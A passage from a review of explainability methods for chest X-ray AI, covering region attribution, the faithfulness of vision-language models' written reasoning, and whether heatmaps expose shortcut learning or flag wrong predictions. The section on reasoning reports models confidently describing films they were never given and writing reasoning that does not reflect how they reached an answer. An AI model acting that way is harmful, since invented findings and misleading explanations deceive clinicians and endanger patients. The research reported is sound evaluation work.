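Δ_c = Σₜ max(0, log p(yₜ | x, q, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log p(yₜ | x_c, q, y₁…yₜ₋₁))

If the answer is the single token "yes" and its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, Δ_c is log 3, or about 1.10. MedFocus also tries four left-right pairs, such as both lungs together, and returns the region or pair with the largest Δ_c. If exp(−Δ_c), which is 0.33 in this example, is at least 0.75 for every candidate, MedFocus returns the whole film instead. It needs token probabilities but no gradients or attention weights. It took 1.65 seconds per question, compared with 0.53 for Grad-CAM and 2.64 for occlusion.

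The formula counts only drops in token probability, so small losses add up over a long answer even if other tokens become more likely. If 100 tokens each lose 1% of their probability, Δ_c is about 1.0 and exp(−Δ_c) is 0.37, well below the threshold. Xiong and colleagues found that MedFocus fell back on the whole film much less often in reasoning mode, and suggest that writing out the steps makes models use the anatomy more consistently. Summing over longer answers could produce the same pattern without any change in how the models use the film.

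### How much of the advantage is real

MedFocus had the highest average IoU on all three datasets, but its lead varied widely. It scored 0.543 on ImaGenome, against 0.392 for the next best method, and 0.330 against 0.227 on PadChest-GR. On VinDr-CXR it scored 0.149, barely ahead of occlusion at 0.136, and a smaller share of its boxed area was correct (16% against 22%).

The reference boxes explain much of this pattern. ImaGenome attaches findings to anatomical regions, and MedFocus chooses from the same set of regions, so a correct choice almost reproduces the reference. Of the 804 ImaGenome questions in direct mode, 767 had an annotation covering a lung, and MedFocus selected each lung, alone or in a pair, about three-quarters of the time. In VinDr-CXR, radiologists drew boxes around the abnormality itself, and a whole lung is a poor match for a nodule. Xiong and colleagues show a case in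 which MedFocus marked lung-sized areas for a small mass with every model they compared. They attribute this to the list of regions, which could be expanded to include smaller ones.

They also checked that the chosen region matters more than others. Blacking it out lowered the average probability of the original answer to 0.22, while blacking out a box of the same size elsewhere left it at 0.57. Part of this gap is expected because MedFocus chooses the candidate region with the largest drop. A black box over a lung also makes the X-ray unrealistic, which is the same replacement problem that affects deletion tests. However, MedFocus scored lower when RadEdit filled the regions with realistic tissue instead (an average of 0.323, compared with 0.379).

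MedFocus is a reasonable way to investigate which part of the chest a model's answer depends on, but its advantage in locating lesions is small on the one dataset with tight bounding boxes.

### Written reasoning and the missing film

Many vision-language models can write out their reasoning, called chain-of-thought, before they answer. Reading it requires no access to the model's internals, and unlike a heatmap, it can name a radiographic sign. However, the model generates the reasoning by the same process as the answer, so the text is not guaranteed to describe accurately how the model reached that answer. How doctors react to the text is a separate question from whether it is faithful.

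Radiologists find the reasoning of vision-language models fairly plausible. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long et al., 2026) collected 103,592 spoken explanations from 501 radiologists and trainees, who marked the places they were describing with a cursor. Three other radiologists scored explanations of 300 films from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. Human explanations averaged 4.81, compared with 4.14 for GPT-5.2, 4.13 for MedGemma 1.5 and 3.89 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 got their lowest scores for location, at 3.79 and 3.50.

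Vision-language models can write plausible reasoning about a film they were never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without attaching any. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other leading models of the time described the missing images in confident detail more than 60% of the time on average. They also trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. It scored higher than the leading vision-language models, beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, and wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. Not every model answers when the film is missing. In Lotfinia and colleagues' study, Gemma-4-26B declined every question about whether a finding was present when it received no film.

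To test whether the models' reasoning depends on the film, Sharma and colleagues removed the film, blacked out the region relevant to the finding, degraded the image, or changed the order of a patient's successive films. Two of the models were versions of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking that they had trained themselves, CheXthought-CoT on the radiologists' explanations and CheXthought-VLM on the explanations plus the cursor positions.

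| | CheXthought-VLM | CheXthought-CoT | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | MedGemma 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a finding with no film | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Still reports the finding after its region is covered | 4% | 6% | 19.6% | 47.4% |
| Recognizes that a film is blurred | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Recognizes low resolution | 90% | 30% | 62% | 12% |
| Describes the change over time correctly, films in order | 95% | – | – | 59% |
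| The same, films in random order | 80% | – | – | 43% |
| The same, films in reverse order | 87% | – | – | 24% |

The result in the first row is the most damaging. Even CheXthought-VLM, which nearly always stopped reporting a finding when its region was covered, invented one every time no X-ray was provided. The prompt was to interpret "this CXR", which may have led the models to respond as if there were one.

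The occlusion rates need careful interpretation. A model that seldom reports disease will also seldom report it after occlusion, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking was right about only 4.3% of abnormal films from two other collections. Several of MedGemma's rates for single findings are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests the groups were very small. Its highest rate was 75%, for pneumothorax, where a black rectangle could look like free air.

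The tests with reordered films avoid this problem because every film is intact. When the order is reversed, a patient who was improving appears to get worse, so a description based on the films should reverse too. MedGemma's accuracy fell from 59% to 24%, which would be expected if the model often described a typical course instead of comparing the films.

Sharma and colleagues also compared heatmaps with text. Training on cursor positions improved radiologists' ratings of the locations named in the reasoning from 4.00 to 4.33 on NIH films, but the average correlation between the model's Grad-CAM maps and the radiologists' cursor marks fell from 0.083 to −0.004. A doctor who saw the more plausible written locations alongside the less plausible heatmaps would not know which to believe.

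### Whether the answer follows the reasoning

A model's written reasoning could depend on the film without affecting its answer. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning to test whether the answer would change. They used 1,000 questions each for LLaVA-Med and MedGemma from VQA-RAD, a dataset that mixes chest films with scans of the head and abdomen. Each model first wrote its reasoning and answer. A second language model then changed one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as left to right or present to absent, and recorded the answer that the new text implied. The score is how often the model then gave the implied answer, counting only edits that should have changed its original answer.

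They fed the edited text back to the model in two ways. The first presented it in the prompt as evidence, with an instruction to rely on it. The second used it in place of the model's own reasoning, so the model only had to complete the answer.

| Answers that followed the edit | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Presented as evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Placed as the model's own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |
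| – edits to presence or absence | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| – edits to left or right | 17.2% | 47.4% |

Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the models were responding to the content. The figures for left and right come from only 29 and 38 questions, but both are low. A model that writes "left" in its reasoning may answer as if it had written "right", which is dangerous when a doctor is about to place a chest drain.

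Bhowal and colleagues conclude that the reasoning influences most answers, but this is a modest result for yes-or-no questions. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged under 11 words, and one example states that the heart "appears to be enlarged". If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, reversing that statement practically supplies the new answer. If the model's answer then changes, this shows that the model is consistent with what it has just written, but not how it came to write it.

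Asking a model for reasoning can also change its answer. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that models often did worse on medical image questions when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly. In Xiong and colleagues' data, MedGemma1.5-4B got 32% of the PadChest-GR questions wrong in direct mode and 50% in reasoning mode, while Gemma3-4B's error rate fell from 52% to 22%. Because the correct answer was always yes, these shifts may only reflect how readily each model outputs yes. Either way, if a doctor gets a direct answer and then asks for reasoning, the reasoning may support a different answer.

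A vision-language model that has learned to associate chest drains with pneumothorax might respond to a film showing a drain by writing "the edge of the collapsed lung is visible" and answering yes. Editing the sentence to say that no edge is visible would probably flip the answer, so the reasoning would pass the test that Bhowal and colleagues used. Removing the drain from the film and asking again would reveal more, because the sentence about the lung edge should then disappear.

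## Whether heatmaps reveal shortcuts

A classifier that has learned a shortcut can still do well on test films from its own hospital, because the shortcut predicts the label there too. Some researchers have looked for shortcuts by studying the heatmaps of classifiers they already suspected. Others have planted a shortcut in the training films, so they knew the right answer, and checked whether the heatmaps marked it. Heatmaps have looked more useful in the audits of suspect classifiers than in the controlled tests.

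### Evidence that chest X-ray classifiers use shortcuts

Pneumonia classifiers can use the hospital as a shortcut. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 films from three hospital systems. About 34% of the films from Mount Sinai in New York had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film gives an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia on the two collections combined. A network could easily produce this ranking. One that Zech and colleagues trained to recognize the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of films.

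Their pneumonia network, trained on both collections, reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new films from the same two hospitals but only 0.815 on films from Indiana. To test whether the hospitals' different pneumonia rates caused this gap, they varied the rates. With equal rates, the network did about as well on films from Indiana as on films from its own hospitals. With a tenfold difference, its score rose on films from its own hospitals but not on those from Indiana. A network can identify the hospital from features such as the metal token that marks the left or right side of the film. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, cites pneumonia networks that relied on these tokens.

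Chest drains have a similar effect on pneumothorax classifiers. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon et al., 2020) reports an AUROC of 0.94 for pneumothorax cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Treatment usually shrinks a pneumothorax, so the cases with a drain should have been harder for a classifier that relied on the edge of the lung.

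Generated images can also reveal such features. *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) describes DiffChest, a model that produces synthetic versions of a patient's film. A radiologist looked for catheters and other possible shortcuts in the synthetic films, and three radiologists then found the same features in a large proportion of the real ones. This confirms that the shortcuts exist in the data, but a separate test is needed to show whether a particular classifier uses them.

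### An audit of COVID-19 classifiers

Early in the pandemic, many groups published classifiers that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately on chest films. Often, all their positive films came from one collection and all their negative films from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such classifiers with DenseNet-121 and audited them in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*.

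They used two training sets. One combined 112,120 negative films from ChestX-ray14 with 408 positive films from various places, many of them cropped from figures in scientific publications. The other combined 96,270 negative films from a hospital in Valencia, Spain, with 1,596 positive films from the same region, so its negative and positive films should have been more alike.

DeGrave and colleagues' two classifiers had AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new films from the collections used to train them, but 0.76 and 0.70 when each was tested on the other's collection. Since 0.5 is chance, they lost roughly half or more of their advantage over guessing. The AUROC also dropped for simpler networks, and when the positive films were limited to those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This last result makes it unlikely that a difference in labelling caused the drop.

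The heatmaps came from expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baseline films instead of using a single black image. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the left and right markers, arrows that appeared only in the published figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. On one positive film, the heatmap was brightest in the bottom corners, outside the lungs.

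DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generative adversarial network to turn negative films into positive-looking ones and the reverse. A generator alters films while a second network tries to tell the altered films from real ones. A reverse generator must be able to restore the original film, which discourages unnecessary changes. When the generator added COVID-19, it made the lungs paler, as real disease does, but it also changed the markers and the brightness of the borders. The classifiers usually assigned the altered films to the new class.

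The generator learned from the films without access to the classifier, so its changes show how the collections differ, including ways that the classifier may ignore. The classifier's response shows only that the changes worked together. To separate them, DeGrave and colleagues edited one feature at a time and compared each edit with 1,000 edits that used random patches of the same size:

| Edit | Logit | Probability of COVID-19 | Random edits with a larger effect |
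|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film given a negative film's marker | 10.00 → 4.37 | Over 0.999 → 0.987 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative film given a positive film's marker | −13.86 → −0.01 | About one in a million → 0.50 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Negative film with the shoulders moved to the top corners | −11.24 → −4.77 | About one in 76,000 → 0.008 | 4 of 1,000 |

Replacing a marker changed the classifier's prediction for one film from almost certainly negative to about even odds, although nothing in the patient's chest had changed. The other two edits did not change the predicted class, so the classifier must have combined several cues. The table covers only three edited films, so it is better evidence that the classifier used these features than of how much they typically affected its predictions.

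### What the heatmaps added to external testing

Testing at another hospital reveals a drop in performance but not its cause. Performance can drop even between two sets of films from the same institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, measured an AUROC of 0.76 for a COVID-19 classifier on one such set and 0.67 on another, collected over a longer period. In their audit, DeGrave and colleagues used heatmaps to identify features that might be influencing predictions, then edited those features to test whether they did.

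Heatmaps can also point to shortcuts that external testing would miss. If patients with COVID-19 are positioned differently from other patients at both hospitals, a classifier that uses position will do well at both. DeGrave and colleagues found that shoulder position differed in a similar way in their two datasets. They also trained networks to recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and these reached AUROCs of about 0.95 or more on the other dataset. They conclude that only a minority of the COVID-19 classifiers' performance came from real signs of disease. That is plausible given the drop in performance and the remaining shortcuts, but they did not measure the share directly.

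Much of this could have been found without heatmaps. The average film from each collection showed differences in the markers and borders. Removing the lungs from the films is another direct test. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* (Antony, Kakileti and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which COVID-19 networks trained on films without the lungs were about as accurate as networks trained on the lungs alone. That result shows the problem more clearly than a heatmap does, though it does not identify the features responsible.

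Anyone who uses heatmaps to look for shortcuts needs to examine many of them. In a news report from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Janizek warns that a classifier can appear to behave well on a few films and that the problems become clear only across many. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes a partly automated way to find and correct shortcuts, intended to reduce how much experts must label.

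### COVID-19 classifiers trained on hospital data

DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative films (Physics World, *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*). *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection* (Harkness, Frangi and colleagues, 2024) evaluated ten published designs on data closer to this ideal. The researchers trained the models on 20,515 examinations from 25 British hospitals, including 8,337 positive ones, then tested them on films from Leeds and on 852 films from Granada, Spain.

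The models performed about as well as radiologists on the British films but poorly on foreign ones. They also failed routinely on mild cases and on patients with other lung diseases, and did better for men than for women. Harkness and colleagues used explanation methods to look for shortcuts and retrained the best three models on films cropped to the lungs, a common precaution. But a heatmap can't reveal every failure they found. If a model mistakes another pneumonia for COVID-19, a faithful map marks the diseased lung, as it should for a correct diagnosis.

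The labels also made shortcuts possible. Harkness and colleagues labelled films by a laboratory test for the virus, and 76 of the 426 positive films from Granada show no visible sign of COVID-19. A model can identify such a film only by chance, from signs that radiologists miss, or from something unrelated to the disease. In the British data, every film from before 2019 counted as negative, so changes in equipment or processing could have predicted the label.

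### Planted shortcuts that the user does not suspect

DeGrave and colleagues had reason to suspect a shortcut because they knew how the COVID-19 datasets had been assembled. A developer inspecting a new classifier may have no such reason. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, simulated this situation with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, but not chest films.

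The training images of a single class contained one of three added features: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on images of children who had not reached puberty. A network counted as reliant on the feature if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched.

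Adebayo and colleagues then compared heatmaps by SSIM, where 1 means identical. The ideal map for a reliant network marks the tag and nothing else. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network's map of a tagged film, with the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
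| Normal network's map of a tagged film, with the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Reliant and normal networks' maps of an untagged film | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The heatmaps marked the tag when the network used it. But they also resembled the ideal map fairly closely when the network ignored the tag, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of a shortcut. Guided backpropagation had the highest score in every row, as one would expect from a method that largely reproduces the image. Matching blank areas may also have raised the scores in the first two rows.

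The third row represents a developer who has only films without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this developer to the problem. For three of the methods, the reliant and normal networks did produce rather different maps, but a developer has no normal network for comparison, and even two sound networks can produce different maps after separate training.

None of the four heatmap methods detected the blurred background, even when the test checked for it. TCAV, which scores concepts chosen by the user, detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it could detect the tag only if the user thought to test for it.

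Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The medians for a classifier that relied on a shortcut were:

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
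| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more doubtful, but a score of 3 is the middle of the scale, and only informed users of TCAV rejected the classifier. The result may depend as much on how people read the maps as on the maps themselves. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a response to this study, used an information-theoretic measure and found that explanations often contain substantial information about a shortcut in a form that people cannot see. Software that searches the maps might therefore find more shortcuts than a person would.

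### Planted shortcuts in chest X-rays

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) planted shortcuts in CheXpert films and trained classifiers to detect cardiomegaly. The shortcuts imitated real artefacts: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, and a slanted area that hid the bottom of the film. Sun and colleagues added one shortcut to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive films and none to the negative films. The test films contained the shortcut in the same proportion, so the AUROC rose as the shortcut became more common and almost reached 1 when every positive film had it.

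They scored each heatmap by the share of the shortcut's pixels that fell within the top 10% of the map, so a random map would score about 0.1. Each test used at most 100 films, all of them films on which the shortcut changed the prediction. Restricting the test to these films is sound because the correct explanation of their predictions must include the shortcut. A second score measured how much the heatmap changed when they added or removed the shortcut.

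Sun and colleagues tested Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, LIME, SHAP and Gifsplanation on a ResNet-50. Gifsplanation generates a counterfactual, an altered X-ray that the classifier would label differently. They also tested Attri-Net, a network that produces a map for each disease and bases its prediction on those maps, so its explanations are not post hoc.

SHAP did best among the post-hoc methods. It marked the tag very well but the bright lines poorly. This version of SHAP scores whole patches of the image, and one patch can cover a whole small tag, while a long thin line crosses many patches. Attri-Net had the most balanced results and was the only method that marked the lines in a form people could interpret. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation did poorly, and guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the classifier used the shortcut.

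Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking an existing classifier and consider it suitable for finding shortcuts. Their results support this for small, compact markers. But their scoring program was given the location of each shortcut, and no person had to notice it among the other highlighted areas. They describe tests with people as the next step.

### Why diffuse cues are harder to see

A heatmap assigns importance to locations, so it is better suited to showing a shortcut confined to one place than one that affects the whole film, such as exposure, contrast or sharpness. In an invented example, a marker of 20 by 20 pixels on a film of 320 by 320 pixels adds 3 to the logit. If a method divides this contribution equally among the marker's 400 pixels, each gets 0.0075, and the marker stands out. If the film's exposure adds 3 instead, each of the 102,400 pixels gets about 0.00003, and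 no region stands out.

If the same film also shows a sign of disease that adds only 0.5 across 2,000 pixels, each of those pixels gets 0.00025, about eight times the exposure's contribution per pixel. The heatmap would therefore highlight the disease, even though the exposure contributed six times as much to the prediction. The values are correct, but a reader sees the brightest area rather than the total contribution of each feature.

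A patient's age is also a hard shortcut to detect in a heatmap, because its signs appear in the bones, aorta and heart, where radiologists also look for disease. DeGrave gives the example of a classifier that recognizes an elderly patient and infers that COVID-19 is more likely. Its heatmap might highlight the heart, and a radiologist could assume the prediction was based on signs of disease. The map cannot show whether the network responded to the heart's size, its outline or the calcium in a nearby artery.

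A developer can test for such properties directly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each learn to detect one property. If a network that detects only sharpness can separate a dataset's positive films from its negative ones, a classifier could use sharpness as a shortcut. Both sharpness and contrast separated the groups in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 dataset, but they did not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

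Patient records provide labels for age and sex. *MIMM-X* (2025) introduced both as shortcuts for pleural effusion in CheXpert, then tried to predict them from the features the network used for effusion. These predictions were close to chance when the network was trained with the MIMM-X method or on a rebalanced dataset, but more than 60% accurate with other methods. Both remedies require the developer to know the shortcut in advance, and rebalancing also requires much more data.

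### Training networks to use the right region

If a misplaced heatmap is a symptom of shortcut learning, training a network to produce better-placed heatmaps might make it work better at new hospitals. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this on two tasks in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. For cardiomegaly, they mixed films from the NIH and PadChest datasets so that 90% of the positive training films came from PadChest, then reversed the pattern in the test films. For pneumonia, they did the same with the direction of the X-ray beam.

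They marked the right region with radiologists' boxes for pneumonia and with a circle that excluded the edges of the film for cardiomegaly. They tried several ways to make the network use it. One shuffled the pixels outside the region during training. ActDiff penalized the network when its features for the full film differed from those for the shuffled film. GradMask and a method called Right for the Right Reasons penalized gradients outside the region. The table gives averages over ten training runs, with IoU measured on integrated-gradients maps:

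| Training | Cardiomegaly AUROC | Cardiomegaly IoU | Pneumonia AUROC | Pneumonia IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled pixels | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary, with no shortcut in the data | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

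The ordinary pneumonia network had an AUROC of 0.20, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the shortcut it had learned tended to predict the wrong label on the test films. ActDiff raised the AUROC to 0.68, even though its heatmaps moved further from the boxes. GradMask produced better heatmaps than ActDiff but raised the AUROC only to 0.49. For cardiomegaly, shuffling the pixels gave the best AUROC, although the average heatmap put even more emphasis on the shoulders. Someone who chose between these networks by their heatmaps would often have picked one with a lower AUROC.

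In a simpler test with artificial images, where the shortcut was a small box in a corner, better heatmaps did go with better generalization. In real films, the right region can contain shortcuts too. For example, the lungs look different when the beam comes from the front instead of the back. The heatmaps may also not have shown what the networks used, in which case IoU could not track the change. Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small datasets and extreme shifts, and several results varied a lot between runs. They now doubt that heatmaps can reveal whether a network has learned the wrong features.

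Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, guide the heatmap of each finding separately. This matters on a film with both an enlarged heart and an effusion, where a single combined region would reward the network for explaining the effusion with the heart. For each finding present, their method computes a Grad-CAM map, keeps the values G that are at least half the maximum, and adds a penalty for whatever lies outside the radiologists' boxes for that finding:

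penalty = 1 − Σ(G × M) / ΣG

Here M is 1 inside the boxes and 0 outside. The penalty is 0 if all the retained colour is inside the boxes. The map need not fill the box, since a box also contains normal tissue. Faruqui and Dubey average the penalty within each finding and then across findings, so that common findings do not dominate. They then multiply it by a weight α and add it to the usual training penalty.

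They trained four networks on 12,000 films from VinDr-CXR and tested them on 1,500 others. Micro-F1 is the F1 score over all 14 findings pooled together. The arrows show the change from no guidance (α = 0) to full guidance (α = 1):

| Network | Share of the heatmap inside the boxes | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 (convolutional) | 0.140 → 0.625 | 0.690 → 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 → 0.551 | 0.617 → 0.654 |
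| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 → 0.403 | 0.632 → 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 → 0.570 | 0.683 → 0.699 |

Most of the improvement in the heatmaps appeared at the lowest weight, 0.1. Accuracy changed little, and since Faruqui and Dubey trained each version only once, chance could explain the differences.

The heatmap scores are hard to interpret because Grad-CAM supplied both the training penalty and the test. Faruqui and Dubey acknowledge that better alignment does not establish faithfulness. Each cell of a Grad-CAM map can reflect a much larger part of the film, so a network could learn to put its strongest late-layer features inside the box while still using a marker or a drain elsewhere. Its heatmaps would then be less likely to expose the shortcut than they were before guidance. Guidance also cannot discourage a network from using a drain that lies inside the box drawn for a pneumothorax. Testing the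 guided networks at another hospital, and on films with the drains edited out, would help show whether they use different evidence or only produce different heatmaps.

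## Whether a heatmap can flag a wrong prediction

Developers display heatmaps partly so that a reader will distrust a prediction when the map highlights the wrong place. Software could run the same check by scoring every map and sending suspicious cases to a radiologist. Both checks work only if heatmaps for wrong predictions differ from those for correct ones. In their COVID-19 audit, DeGrave and colleagues could compare many films and edit some of them to test a suspicion, but a doctor has only one film and its map, with no label to show whether the prediction is correct.

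### The argument about individual patients

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that post-hoc explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour but cannot assure anyone that the model is right about an individual patient. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, summarize the reason: users often cannot tell whether the explanation of a single case makes sense, so they rely on unfounded intuition.

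Suppose a classifier reports pneumonia and the heatmap highlights the base of the right lung. The map shows only the location, so it would look the same whether the classifier responded to a consolidation there, a blood vessel, or the shadow of a breast. A doctor who already suspects pneumonia will probably assume that the classifier detected a consolidation.

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap is not evidence that a prediction is true, because it only explains how the model reached it. In a 2020 talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi proposed that developers use explanations to audit models for flaws and biases. Ghassemi said doctors instead need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data did not include patients like theirs.

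### Replies to the argument

Cinà and colleagues defend explanations in healthcare but largely accept the criticism of them for images. A single pixel has no meaning of its own, so when a map highlights what a doctor recognizes as a kidney, nobody knows whether the network recognized a kidney too. They think explanations work better for patient records, where a highlighted glucose value means the same thing to everyone. They also suggest that doctors could help uncover faults in the model as a whole by reporting odd explanations. For heatmaps, this would work only if odd maps were more common when the prediction is wrong.

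Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, replies that human experts are prone to confirmation bias too, and that scientists routinely learn from imperfect approximations. Oh's main example is a study of pancreas tissue in which explanations of a neural network suggested that fat cells lie closer to the insulin-producing islets in people with type 2 diabetes. The researchers then measured the distances and tested the difference statistically. This is a good defence of heatmaps as a source of hypotheses, but a doctor looking at one patient's film has no comparable way to test what the map suggests.

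Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) argue in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that explanations can help users distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. They cite *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), which reports one experiment with factory workers and another with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions. The factory workers' results fit the claim, since they overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions with heatmaps and 86.4% without. The radiologists, however, overruled fewer wrong predictions with heatmaps (50.8%) than without (57.7%). Their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on films with and without lesions) still rose from 79.1% to 83.8% with heatmaps, because they accepted more of the correct predictions.

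The radiologists' figures for wrong predictions are uncertain. The classifier's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 50 films (two missed lesions and three false alarms), and Senoner and colleagues give no significance test for the difference. Even so, the experiment provides no evidence that heatmaps helped radiologists catch errors on chest films.

### Scoring a map by anatomical enrichment

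Chapagai and colleagues tested whether software could use heatmaps to detect wrong predictions. They trained DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on NIH films and ran both on 25,554 test films: 21,834 from the NIH, 720 from Stanford (CheXpert) and 3,000 from Hanoi (VinDr-CXR). Each model made one decision per finding on each film, with 12 findings for the NIH and Hanoi films and eight for the Stanford films, for a total of 303,768 decisions per model.

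A flag is a decision that a finding is present. Between 47% and 66% of flags were wrong, depending on the model and hospital, so there were many errors to detect.

They scored each map by its anatomical enrichment, which is the share of the map's total inside the chest region divided by the share of the film that the region covers:

E = (Σᵢ∈R Mᵢ / Σᵢ Mᵢ) / (|R| / |Ω|)

Here Mᵢ is the map's value at pixel i, with negative values set to zero, R is the region containing the lungs and heart, and Ω is the whole film. If 80% of the attribution falls in a region that covers half the film, E is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A map spread evenly over the film scores 1, and the highest possible score in this example is 2. Dividing by the region's share of the film matters because hospitals frame the chest differently, and a closely cropped film would otherwise score higher for the same map.

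If the claim about heatmaps is right, correct flags should have higher enrichment than wrong ones. Chapagai and colleagues measured this with an AUROC for error detection, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag has higher enrichment than a randomly chosen wrong one.

### Model confidence as the rival signal

A hospital can already use the model's confidence to flag likely errors, so a heatmap is worth checking only if it adds something. Confidence is also hard to improve on. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, including one of chest X-rays for pneumonia. None of the more elaborate scores consistently outperformed the probability that the classifier gives its chosen answer. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger,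 Lüth and Klein (2022) also found that this simple score was the best overall in a large comparison.

A neural network's confidence scores can still help detect its errors when it is overconfident, as neural networks often are. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two models that make the same predictions. One model's probabilities are accurate, while the other's all fall between 90% and 100%. Both detect errors with an AUROC of 0.82 because they rank the cases in the same order. The overconfident model only needs a different cut-off for sending cases to a radiologist.

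Chapagai and colleagues used the margin, the distance between a film's logit and the decision threshold, as their main measure of confidence. They added a second measure, how closely the predictions for a film and its mirror image agree. They then fitted an error detector that combined the two measures, with and without enrichment, on half of the NIH test patients, and tested it on the other half and at the other two sites. The last column of the table shows how much the detector's AUROC changed when enrichment was included:

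| Flags by | Margin alone | Enrichment alone | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet-121, CheXpert | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet-121, VinDr-CXR | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| ViT-B/16, CheXpert | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| ViT-B/16, VinDr-CXR | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

Enrichment alone was close to chance everywhere except for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, and it was worse than the margin in every row. The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 from adding it to this detector, for either model at any site. Enrichment and the margin were almost uncorrelated among flags, so enrichment carried different information, but that information had little to do with whether the flag was correct.

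Confidence is also a modest signal of whether a prediction is wrong. In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the largest margins reduced this to 42.1%, and keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting by enrichment raised the share of wrong flags from 63.6% to 64.8%.

### A relationship that reversed between hospitals

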